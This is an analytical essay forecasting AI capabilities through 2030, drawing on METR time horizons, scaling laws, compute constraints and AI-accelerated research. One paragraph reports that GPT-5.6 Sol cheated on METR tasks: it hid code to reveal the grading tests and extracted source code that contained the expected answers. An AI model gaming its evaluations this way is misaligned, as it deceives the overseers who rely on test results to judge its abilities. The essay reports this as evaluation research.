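Researchers disagree about whether anyone can forecast what an existing model could do with later methods. The optimists expect gains from elicitation to follow regular curves, much as gains from training do. If so, a new scaffold would rarely double the score of a well-tested model, and testers could measure what $10,000, $100,000 and $1 million of effort achieve, then extend the curve. The optimists say this would give a range of likely results, not a guarantee, and that the range would improve as people check old forecasts. UK AISI also thinks elicitation experiments are promising as a cheap forecasting tool.

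Pessimists expect long periods of little improvement, with occasional large gains. A new method might do nothing for one model and improve another tenfold, so past gains would be a poor guide to the size of the next.

The differences between these results suggest that scaffolds bring large gains when testers have neglected them and modest gains otherwise. The rise from 5% to 71% started from a very weak set-up, and Starace's 28 points are the difference between a good scaffold and a poor one. METR's 8 points and OpenAI's small gains in security came on top of competent training.

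Reasoning training doesn't fit the pattern. It produced a gain of around ten in models that were already competently trained, and the earlier scaffold experiments would not have revealed it. For a fixed model, new training methods seem to be the main source of unpredictability.

### Has reinforcement learning used up the gap?

A related argument, raised in the discussion of the LessWrong post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, is that most of the large gains have already been made. (An overhang is ability that a model has but nobody has yet drawn out.) The reasoning is that, on the kinds of task developers use for reinforcement learning, this training should already have drawn out most of what the model can do with a similar amount of computing per answer.

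The model might still be capable of more than it shows on messier tasks, where results are hard to check. As a rough limit, defenders of the argument suggest assuming that better elicitation would make the model as good at messy tasks as it already is at checkable ones. They also allow that using far more computing on each answer might bring some abilities forward by 6 to 12 months, though at a much higher price.

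One commenter similarly argued that the best scaffold of three years later would probably not have changed the results drastically, because METR's work on scaffolds had gained little compared with waiting six months for developers to train their models better. The commenter worried more about training, because the arrival of reasoning models had shown that there was an overhang there, and it was unclear how much remained.

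Others replied that developers had concentrated on programming because it was lucrative. Agents that ran a simulated shop or used a web browser still made errors that coding agents had largely stopped making, and the same effort might improve them a lot. A more speculative worry is that today's elicitation methods may stop working on much more advanced systems, widening the gap again.

The gpt-oss results support the argument when it is applied to security puzzles, where earlier reinforcement learning had left little for the attackers' training to add. I find it convincing for similar tasks, including much of the board's programming test. It is much weaker for tasks that developers have never trained models on, which may include some of the most harmful ones, since companies have no commercial reason to train for them.

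### The board's model in 2030

Suppose the best methods available to the team improve each year by as much as tripling training compute would. Three years of improvement are then equivalent to 27 times the compute (3 × 3 × 3). To convert this into a time horizon, the forecaster needs to know how the horizon changes with training compute. Suppose it doubles whenever compute triples, which is another invented figure. The horizon then doubles three times, from 16 hours to 128 hours, or 16 eight-hour working days.

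Multiplying the yearly factors is valid only if each one measures what that year's new methods add to the old ones, but published gains are usually measured against a plainer model. Multiplying the survey's figures for tools, step-by-step reasoning and a verifier would give 20 × 9 × 26, or 4,680, which is not credible. Davidson and colleagues suspected that combining methods brings diminishing returns but had too little data to show it. Their best illustration is AlphaCode, a programming system whose developers added six improvements in turn. The share of problems solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, but three of the six steps lowered it slightly.

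Methods don't always overlap, though. *Learn Like Humans* (2026) describes a self-reflection method that added 7.31% on reasoning tasks when the model also took the most common of several answers, against 2.66% with other prompting methods. In the same experiments, models with higher starting scores tended to have smaller relative gains, partly because a model that already scores 80% can't improve by more than a quarter. On reasoning tasks alone, there was no significant link between starting score and gain.

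Here is how the board's answer changes under four assumptions:

| Assumption | Factor for each year | Total | Time horizon in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady gains | 3, 3, 3 | 27 | 128 hours |
| Half of each later gain overlaps with earlier methods | 3, 1.7, 1.7 | 9 | 64 hours |
| Each year's gain is half the one before | 3, 1.7, 1.3 | 6.8 | 54 hours |
| Steady gains plus one tenfold advance | 3, 3, 30 | 270 | about 550 hours |

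"Half" here means half on a multiplicative scale, so two gains of 1.7 make one gain of about 3. In the third row, the total would never pass 9 and the horizon would never pass 64 hours, however long the team waited. In the first row, the horizon keeps doubling every year.

The factor of 3 is only an assumption. It is close to the estimates of 3 to 4 a year collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, but those measure how much less compute developers need to train a new model to a given level, so they are probably too high for old weights. Even for new models the rate is in dispute, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a vastly higher one. For comparison, a tenfold gain from reasoning training, spread over three years, is about 2.2 a year, so steady gains of 3 would require more than one advance of that size by 2030.

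The budget may rule out some advances. Epoch AI thinks reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute that went into a model. If the board's model cost $100 million to train, 20% would be $20 million, far more than the team's $1 million. The team might get much of the benefit for less by training on the written reasoning of a newer model. With that budget, the second and third rows look most plausible to me. The fourth becomes a serious possibility if someone else pays for the breakthrough and publishes a cheap way to copy it.

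## Projecting the frontier from capability trends

The team with $1 million would presumably get more out of the models of 2030 than out of the board's old file. To estimate how much more, forecasters plot each past model's performance against its release date, fit a line and extend it.

Each model in such a record already had the scaffold and post-training available at the time, so a forecaster who extends the trend line and then adds a factor for better elicitation counts much of the same progress twice.

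### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known record of this kind is METR's series of time horizons. The group publishes its current figures and an account of the method in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The method has five steps:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and security to do each task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one expert takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours.
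2. Testers choose a scaffold for the model on a small practice set. They then run the agent six times on every task in a larger set and check the runs for cheating.
3. They fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to estimate the agent's chance of success on a task of any length.
4. They find the length at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the model's time horizon.
5. They plot the horizons of the leading models against release date, on a scale where each doubling takes up the same height, and fit a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

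The curve in the third step can be written as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon and *β* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%. If *h* is two hours and *β* is 1, the agent has an 80% chance of success on half-hour tasks and a 33% chance on four-hour ones.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, so an agent may reliably complete some two-hour tasks and consistently fail others. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

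The human in the comparison is skilled but doesn't know the project, like a new hire or a freelancer. A long task has to be a single piece of work that is hard to split up. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

### The doubling time

METR's original chart, published in March 2025, showed the frontier horizon doubling about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded the task set from 170 to 228, and the tasks that take a human eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Its estimate of the doubling time depends on where the trend line starts: 196.5 days over the whole record, 130.8 days since 2023 and 88.6 days since 2024.

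With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165.3 days. The trend is steeper with the new tasks because the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

The chart's next big revision came on 20 November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results on a suite with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

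That is about 110 days, a little slower than the 88.6 days METR had found in January for models since 2024. The tasks are different, so this isn't good evidence of a slowdown, but it does mean the November figure isn't evidence of a further speed-up.

### The board's frontier question

Suppose that in January 2027 the best models the team can use have a time horizon of 40 hours on the board's software tasks. The figure is illustrative, though close to the working week in METR's update. If the doubling time stays at *d* days, the horizon after *T* days is:

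*H* = 40 hours × 2^(*T*/*d*)

There are 1,096 days between January 2027 and January 2030. Counting a work-year as 2,000 hours, the answers are:

| Trend extended | Doubling time | Growth over three years | Time horizon in January 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time Horizon 1.1, whole record | 196.5 days | 48 times | about 1 work-year |
| Time Horizon 1.1, since 2023 | 130.8 days | 333 times | about 7 work-years |
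| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 1,024 times | about 20 work-years |
| Time Horizon 1.1, since 2024 | 88.6 days | about 5,300 times | about 106 work-years |

Three of these rows come from the same January 2026 release and differ only in the year the trend line starts. Moving the start from 2019 to 2024 makes the projection about 110 times larger.

Even for the period since 2023 alone, METR's confidence interval for the doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days, which would put the 2030 horizon anywhere from about 2 to 24 work-years. The choice of tasks also affects the projection. Extending the old version's doubling time of 165.3 days gives 2 work-years instead of 7.

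No choice of period is neutral. A long record includes more models, so a few lucky results affect the trend less, but its early points are GPT-2 and GPT-3, which developers built quite differently from today's agents. A short record is more relevant but may reflect a temporary burst of progress. The 88.6-day row seems the least trustworthy, because it uses about two years of data to forecast three years, and METR gives no confidence interval for it.

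Even the slowest row comes to about 1,900 hours, far more than the 54 to 64 hours that seemed plausible for the 2027 weights in the fixed-model case.

The other three rows also show a problem with the board's specification. Its longest tasks take a year, so an agent with a seven-year horizon would pass nearly all of them, and the test could only show that its horizon was more than a year. Adding longer tasks would be difficult, because someone would have to invent a single indivisible job that takes an engineer 20 years, and nobody could time a human doing it.

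### Errors in the human times

The method depends on knowing how long tasks take people, but for most long tasks METR relies on estimates. Time Horizon 1.1 includes 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed humans on only five of them.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how uncertainty in human completion times affects METR's results. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change the estimated time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for people who tried a task and failed would raise them by 28% to 47%. However, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

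An error that affects all tasks equally doesn't change the slope of the trend line. For example, if every task takes twice as long as METR believes, every model's horizon doubles. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have introduced such an error by giving its harder tasks to more skilled people, and the public data can't rule this out.

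A 10% error in the doubling time greatly changes a three-year projection. Shortening the 130.8-day doubling time by 10% raises the growth factor from 333 to about 640, and lengthening it by 10% lowers the factor to about 200. An error of a factor of 2.3 in the starting horizon shifts the projection by about five months at the 130.8-day rate.

A doubling of the time horizon may not always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the horizons of 26 models without METR's assumption that tasks get steadily harder for AI with each doubling of the time they take humans. The assumption holds fairly well for most task lengths, but between about 2 and 30 minutes the difficulty barely rises. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

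Frontier models crossed this easy stretch between early 2023, when GPT-4's horizon was under four minutes, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reached an hour. A trend line fitted to data from 2023 or 2024 onward includes gains from that stretch, so it may overstate how fast models improve on longer tasks.

But this can't explain all of the recent speed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, had a horizon of 320 minutes. That is 2.4 doublings in nine months, or one every 3.7 months, and the whole increase was above the easy stretch. Two models with wide error bars are weak evidence of a trend, but the result is close to METR's November figure.

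### When models outgrow the tasks

To locate the 50% point, testers need tasks the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually passes. When a model passes almost everything, the curve crosses 50% somewhere beyond the longest tasks, and small changes in the data move that point a long way.

Time Horizon 1.1 reached this stage within weeks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end is no higher than the central estimate for Opus 4.5, and the high end is longer than a working week. In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

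METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged the model to be a roughly on-trend advance, based partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. That is a reasonable way to assess a model, but a forecaster can't then use that judgment as independent evidence that the trend has continued.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard scaffold. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions that would reveal the tests used for grading, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts. A rising rate of cheating distorts a trend more than a constant rate does, because it affects new models more than old ones and so changes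 the slope.

### Work without a checkable answer

The November update addressed saturation by adding longer tasks, though the human times for the new suite are mostly estimates. It also added open-ended tasks that call for judgment, which METR considers relevant to automating AI research. Models did much worse on these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and found none useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

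Models have improved even at tasks that require judgment. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" for evaluation design, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". But there are few judgment tasks, and two verbal ratings aren't enough to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

Company data suggest that AI does much worse on ordinary work than on test tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI on real work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates for the same models based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer.

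Some of this gap probably comes from measurement. An employee who knows the project finishes a task faster than METR's outsiders would, so the same task counts as shorter. Naam also discusses the objection that some tasks may be impossible. If a fifth of the requests at every length were impossible as stated, no model could succeed on more than 80% of them. But such effects seem unlikely to account for a factor of 33.

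A projection depends on whether the gap stays constant. A constant factor of 33 is about five doublings, so abilities shown on the tests would reach real work 18 months later if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or 2.7 years later if it doubles every 196.5 days. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would suggest. Four months of data from one company is weak evidence, but if the pattern holds, the lag will keep growing and METR's doubling times will be too short for real work.

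The board asked about tasks that hidden tests can grade, which are close to those in METR's trend, so the trend is a safer basis for an answer. If the board had asked how much of a software company's work the team could automate by 2030, even the one-year answer would look too high as a central estimate.

### Many benchmarks on one scale

A forecaster can also avoid depending on a single set of tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that a benchmark can distinguish between models only while they score in the middle of its range. Two models that both score 0% may differ greatly in ability, and so may two that both score 100%. Models now pass through the middle of the range so quickly that no single benchmark covers a long period.

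The solution is to combine many benchmarks statistically. Each model gets one number for its ability, *C*, and each benchmark gets one for its difficulty, *D*, on the same scale. The expected score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

The number *a* reflects how sharply a benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best reproduce all the known scores. If an old model was scored on benchmarks 1 and 2 and a new one on benchmarks 2 and 3, their results on benchmark 2 put both models and all three benchmarks on one scale. Two models that share no benchmark can also be compared, as long as other models connect them. The fit doesn't use release dates, so any trend over time that appears afterwards comes from the scores.

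*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses this scale to forecast frontier ability three years ahead by extending the trend. An invented example shows how such a forecast becomes a score. Suppose the best model has an ability of 3, frontier ability rises by 1 a year, and a hard benchmark has a difficulty of 5 and an *a* of 1.5. The expected scores are then:

| | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
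|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Expected score | 5% | 18% | 50% | 82% |

Ability rises steadily, but the score rises slowly at first, gains 32 points in each of the last two years and would then flatten out. Someone who extended the first year's 13-point gain in a straight line would predict a score of 44% after three years. The common scale avoids this mistake, and it can outlast any one benchmark because researchers can keep linking harder ones to it.

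A single ability score hides the fact that models are much better at some things than others, and it is weighted towards the skills people have written tests for, which mostly involve work with checkable answers. "Three more units of ability" also means little to a board. To convert ability scores into time horizons, a forecaster has to compare the two for models that have both, then extend that relationship to stronger models. Naam's comparison relied on such a conversion. For horizons beyond 16 hours, the conversion is limited by the same shortage of long, properly timed tasks as METR's chart.

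The joined scale is most useful for checking the direction of the trend. If ability on that scale had stopped rising while METR's horizons kept doubling, the doubling would probably have come from something peculiar to METR's tasks.

### The shape of the curve

All the answers to the board's frontier question so far assume that the doubling time stays constant, which is what exponential growth means. Changing that assumption has a bigger effect than anything else in the calculation. Here are four curves that start from the same 40 hours, the first three with an initial doubling time of 130.8 days:

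| Shape | Time horizon in January 2030 |
|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before | about 3,200 work-years |
| Constant doubling time | about 7 work-years |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time than the one before | about 1.7 work-years |
| Logistic curve with a ceiling of 160 hours | about 4 work-weeks |

In the top row, the horizon would become infinite after about 3.6 years, because the time needed for each doubling shrinks towards zero. The figure of 3,200 work-years shows how soon a small, steady acceleration pushes a projection past the point where task length is meaningful, and it should not be taken literally.

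METR's own doubling times support faster-than-exponential growth, since they get shorter the later the trend line starts. A plausible cause is that AI now speeds up AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR report that found capabilities at Anthropic advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate.

METR argues for the exponential because it fitted the horizons of models released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. That comparison is now old and leaves out most of the period in which progress sped up.

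Doubling times would also be shorter for later starting dates if the rate of progress had stepped up once and then held steady. Reasoning training is the obvious candidate for the cause of such a step. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports a speed-up on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, the fields where reasoning training had helped most. It found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that models attempt without outside tools. Epoch AI cautions that the benchmark had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect.

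If reinforcement learning caused the step, the faster rate may not last. The post *METR Time Horizons*, written after the January release, put growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Developers could at first expand reinforcement learning very quickly because it used a small part of their computing. Once it uses a large part, it can grow only about as fast as their total computing. A doubling time of 3.6 months is also almost exactly tenfold a year, so METR's results as of November 2026 showed neither the predicted slowdown nor further acceleration.

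*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially? A Competing Hypothesis*, a February 2026 paper, presents the argument for levelling off. It fits a logistic curve to METR's horizons and puts the inflection point, after which growth slows, in the past. It also models ordinary training and reasoning training as separate sources of progress, each of which can run out. In response to such suggestions, METR says it has seen no sign of growth slowing. The first half of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the early data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

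The evidence so far favors METR's side of this argument, and a single logistic curve with its inflection point before 2026 looks wrong. On such a curve, the horizon should have gained fewer hours in each period after early 2026. Instead, it rose from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about a working week within a year. The two measurements use different tasks, but the increase is far too large for that difference to explain.

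Growth could still level off before 2030, and METR's reply doesn't rule that out. In the bottom row of the table, the 2030 horizon depends almost entirely on the ceiling. Doubling the ceiling to 320 hours would nearly double the horizon, while changing the initial growth rate would hardly affect it. Forecasters can't tell from the data where a ceiling is until growth starts to slow. A forecaster who expects a ceiling within three years needs a reason from outside the trend, such as a shortage of chips, electricity or money for larger training runs.

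## Projecting from compute, algorithms and physical limits

A trend line shows how fast AI has improved but not why. A forecaster who expects the pace to change has to look at what drives improvement, mainly training compute and the efficiency of the algorithms. The forecaster first estimates what training error a model will reach with more compute and better algorithms, then estimates how well a model with that error will do on actual tasks. Forecasters usually predict the error well but often predict task performance poorly.

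### From compute to training error

In its main training run, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its error, which researchers call loss, is high when the model gave little probability to the tokens that actually came next. A scaling law relates this error to compute:

error = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−*α*)

Here *C* is the training compute. *E* is the error that would remain even with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. *A* sets the size of the rest of the error, and *α* controls how quickly that part shrinks as *C* grows. Researchers train a series of small models, fit the curve to the models' errors and extend it to a model that would be too expensive to train as an experiment.

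The reducible error, the part above the floor, shrinks slowly as compute grows. With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute removes about 11% of it, and halving it takes about a million times the compute.

Better algorithms reduce the error too. A new method that reaches the same error with a third of the compute triples efficiency. To account for these gains, forecasters replace *C* in the formula with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some base year.

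If, for illustration, compute grew fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute would grow 12-fold a year, or 1,728-fold in three years. Since 1,728^(−0.05) is about 0.69, the reducible error would fall by about 31%. If the floor were 1.7 and today's best model had an error of 2.0, the best model three years later would have an error of about 1.91. The board couldn't tell from that number alone what software the model could write.

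### How fast the inputs are growing

The figure of fourfold annual growth in compute comes from Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in August 2024. By comparison, mobile phone adoption grew twofold a year and human genome sequencing 3.3-fold a year at their peaks.

More recent figures cover chips, data centers and spending rather than single training runs. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The record for the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold a year. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Fourfold annual growth in training compute therefore still looks possible for the leading companies, though the world's supply of chips is growing more slowly.

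Efficiency is much less certain. The usual estimates are the 3 to 4 a year mentioned earlier for the board's old model, but MIRI's estimate of up to 60 would change the calculation enormously:

| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly growth in efficiency | Effective compute after three years | Fall in reducible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 3 times | about 420 times | 26% |
| 4 times | 3 times | 1,728 times | 31% |
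| 4 times | 60 times | about 14 million times | 56% |

The last row has 8,000 times as much effective compute as the middle row, but the error falls by less than twice as much. Whether that difference matters depends on how lower error affects task performance.

### From training error to task performance

A small fall in error can bring a large gain on one task and none on another. On some tasks, models score close to zero until they reach a certain size, and somewhat larger models do well. Researchers call such abilities emergent. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites research on emergent abilities and other irregular patterns, including tasks on which larger models do worse and tasks on which scores fall and then recover.

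Some of this suddenness comes from the choice of metric. Imagine a task with 20 steps, all of which have to be right, and assume that a mistake in one step doesn't make a mistake in another more likely:

| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Chance of finishing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 1% |
| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 36% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% |

Testers will see steady progress if they count correct steps, but almost none for a long time and then a large jump if they count finished tasks.

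It therefore makes sense to forecast the success rate per step and convert it into the chance of finishing the task, but the conversion magnifies errors. For a 20-step task, a forecast of 97% per step implies a 54% chance of finishing, and a forecast of 98% implies 67%. Reporting only the per-step rate isn't enough, because an attacker who gets 19 of 20 steps right may still not get into the network. The research that *Small-Scale Experiments* cites also suggests that a well-chosen metric removes only some of the irregularity.

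*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) examined how often predictions work for individual downstream tasks, the ones people test a model on after training. It used data and models from two earlier projects and found that, more often than not, no predictable scaling law existed. *Small-Scale Experiments* quotes a figure from this research that as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. Some scores jumped, some went up and down, and some showed no trend. Changing the training text, or the text used to measure the error, could change the scaling law for the same task.

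These results come from only two projects, which may share biases, and better curve-fitting methods might correct some of the failed predictions. But they are a good reason to check that a particular task scales predictably before extending its curve.

Predictions of a model's abilities work better when the training data stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* describes a 2025 result in which a model's error on its training text corresponded to its abilities across different sizes and architectures, as long as researchers kept the data fixed. A company planning a larger version of its current model can use this result, but it mostly can't be used to forecast the frontier of 2030. By then developers will have changed their data many times and added a lot of reinforcement learning, which the law for next-token error doesn't cover.

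*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaced the formula with a neural network, trained on the records of openly available models to predict how their accuracy would develop on 66 tasks. The network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. Both errors look small for such an irregular subject, possibly because many scores change little over the forecast period, so almost any prediction comes close. The network also uses a record of the model's accuracy so far, which won't exist in January 2027 for a model that a developer starts training in 2029.

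### Observational scaling laws

Training many models just to fit a curve is expensive, and outsiders can't do it for the largest ones. Ruan (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, instead used about 100 models that developers had already published. Plotting all their scores against compute would give a messy picture, because some developers get much more out of the same compute than others. Observational scaling laws deal with this in three stages:

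1. The forecaster takes the models' scores on standard benchmarks and reduces them to a few numbers that account for most of the differences between models. These numbers represent general capability.
2. For each family of models (different sizes that one developer trained in much the same way), the forecaster fits a line relating general capability to the logarithm of training compute. An inefficient family gets a lower line.
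3. The forecaster fits an S-shaped curve relating general capability to the score on the task in question, then extends it to stronger models.

This avoids training error altogether. It resembles the common scale for many benchmarks described earlier, but it relates capability to compute instead of calendar time.

Ruan found that several abilities that had seemed to emerge suddenly followed smooth S-shaped curves, which could be predicted from smaller models. Ruan could also predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from simpler, non-agentic tests. Ruan used the same method to predict how the benefit of step-by-step reasoning, or of taking the most common of several answers, would change as models improved. In the fixed-model case, the method can also be used to estimate how much a technique developed on one model will help a weaker one.

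The results predate reasoning training, which has brought uneven gains across subjects. A forecaster who extends the old curves assumes that general capability will keep the same relation to performance on the task, but a new kind of training can change that relation. Forecasters also can't fit the curve until some models have begun to succeed. On the simulated networks that OpenAI used to test gpt-oss, every model scored zero without hints, so forecasters can't tell from those scores where the rise will begin.

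An observational law is probably the best way to predict scores from compute on the board's programming tasks, where many models already have partial success. For a rare and dangerous ability that no model has shown so far, compute projections can show how much stronger models will be in general, but not when that ability will appear.

### What could hold back growth in compute

Projections of compute can also set an upper limit on the frontier case, if something prevents developers from building and running ever larger clusters of chips. In 2024, Epoch AI examined four possible constraints: electricity, chip manufacturing, data and the "latency wall". It concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030. The Decoder, a technology news site, compared the increase from GPT-4 to a run of that size with the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4, each about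 10,000-fold. If compute grows fourfold a year, a 10,000-fold increase takes about six and a half years, so a trend starting from GPT-4's release in March 2023 would reach that size in late 2029.

**Electricity.** The Decoder reported from the same research that by 2030 a training run could probably get 1 to 5 gigawatts from a local power supply, or 2 to 45 if it were spread over distant sites. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* quotes a later Epoch AI projection that, if trends held, the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts, well above the local range.

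In a later paper on power demand, Epoch AI estimated the capacity of all US AI data centers at about 5 gigawatts. It expected that the largest training run of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts, or roughly one to three times the capacity of those data centers when the paper came out. Developers would probably have to spread such a run over several sites.

The two main bottlenecks in chip manufacturing in 2024 were advanced packaging, which joins chips and memory into one unit, and high-bandwidth memory. Newer figures suggest that the overall supply of AI compute could also become a limit. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows 2.5-fold, their share rises by a factor of 1.6 each year and quadruples in three years. By 2028 it would be between 80% and 120%, and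 a share above 100% is impossible.

So either chip production has to speed up, or the leading companies' compute has to grow more slowly. They could delay the effect on training by moving compute from other uses. Epoch AI found that AI's power use was split about equally between training, experiments and serving customers. If compute is split similarly, moving all of it into training would triple training compute, but only once, and would leave none for serving customers.

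The supply of good human writing grows far more slowly than training compute. Developers can add images, video and model-generated text. They can also use more compute for reinforcement learning, which needs tasks with checkable answers rather than more text. A data shortage would therefore probably slow progress most on tasks without such answers.

**Money.** Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, an annual rate of about $40 billion. The company spent $433 million in all of 2023. If its spending quadrupled every year for three more years, the annual rate would reach about $2.6 trillion, roughly a twelfth of current US GDP.

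Revenue has kept up so far. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. The rate rose mainly because Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year, became a larger part of the total. Todd leaves open whether Anthropic can keep growing that fast once it accounts for most of the revenue. Another three years of such growth seems very unlikely, since even fourfold annual growth would bring revenue to trillions of dollars.

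Time limits the size of a training run because each training step starts from the result of the one before. A step has a minimum duration, since data has to pass through the model's layers in order and the chips have to exchange results. Adding chips lets each step handle more data but can't shorten it below that minimum, a limit called the latency wall. A developer can train for longer, but a two-year run ends with methods and chips that are two years old. Data centers and power plants also take years to build, so forecasters can see much of the capacity for 2028 already under construction or in published plans. They have much less evidence of this kind for 2030.

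Epoch AI's later report *AI in 2030* still considered it feasible for the trends in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy to continue to 2030. The reasons it found most credible for a departure from trend were a change in investor sentiment or regulation, a shortage of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research. Only the automation of AI research would make growth faster.

A slowdown in compute would have a smaller effect than the size of these obstacles suggests. If training compute grows 2.5-fold a year instead of fourfold, and efficiency still triples, effective compute after three years is about 420 times today's. The faster trend reaches that level in about 2.4 years, so the slowdown leaves progress about seven months behind. If training compute stopped growing in January 2027, efficiency gains alone would still bring as much progress by January 2030 as the faster trend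 brings in about 16 months.

That calculation is somewhat optimistic because researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so a halt in chip supplies would also slow efficiency gains. Still, resource limits look more likely to delay the frontier case by months or a year or two than to stop it near today's level.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Research produces the gains in efficiency, and AI now does part of that research. If AI speeds up the research, the next models improve sooner and may speed it up further. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a workshop on the subject, and *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes two opposed views. Some observers see the growing use of AI in laboratories as a sign that full automation is coming, perhaps with AI's abilities accelerating rapidly. Others see it as a mundane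 extension of existing software tools.

The best evidence so far comes from one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusual access to the company's internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

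One estimate is that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have been surprising. The published part of the evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. After October 2025, this index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

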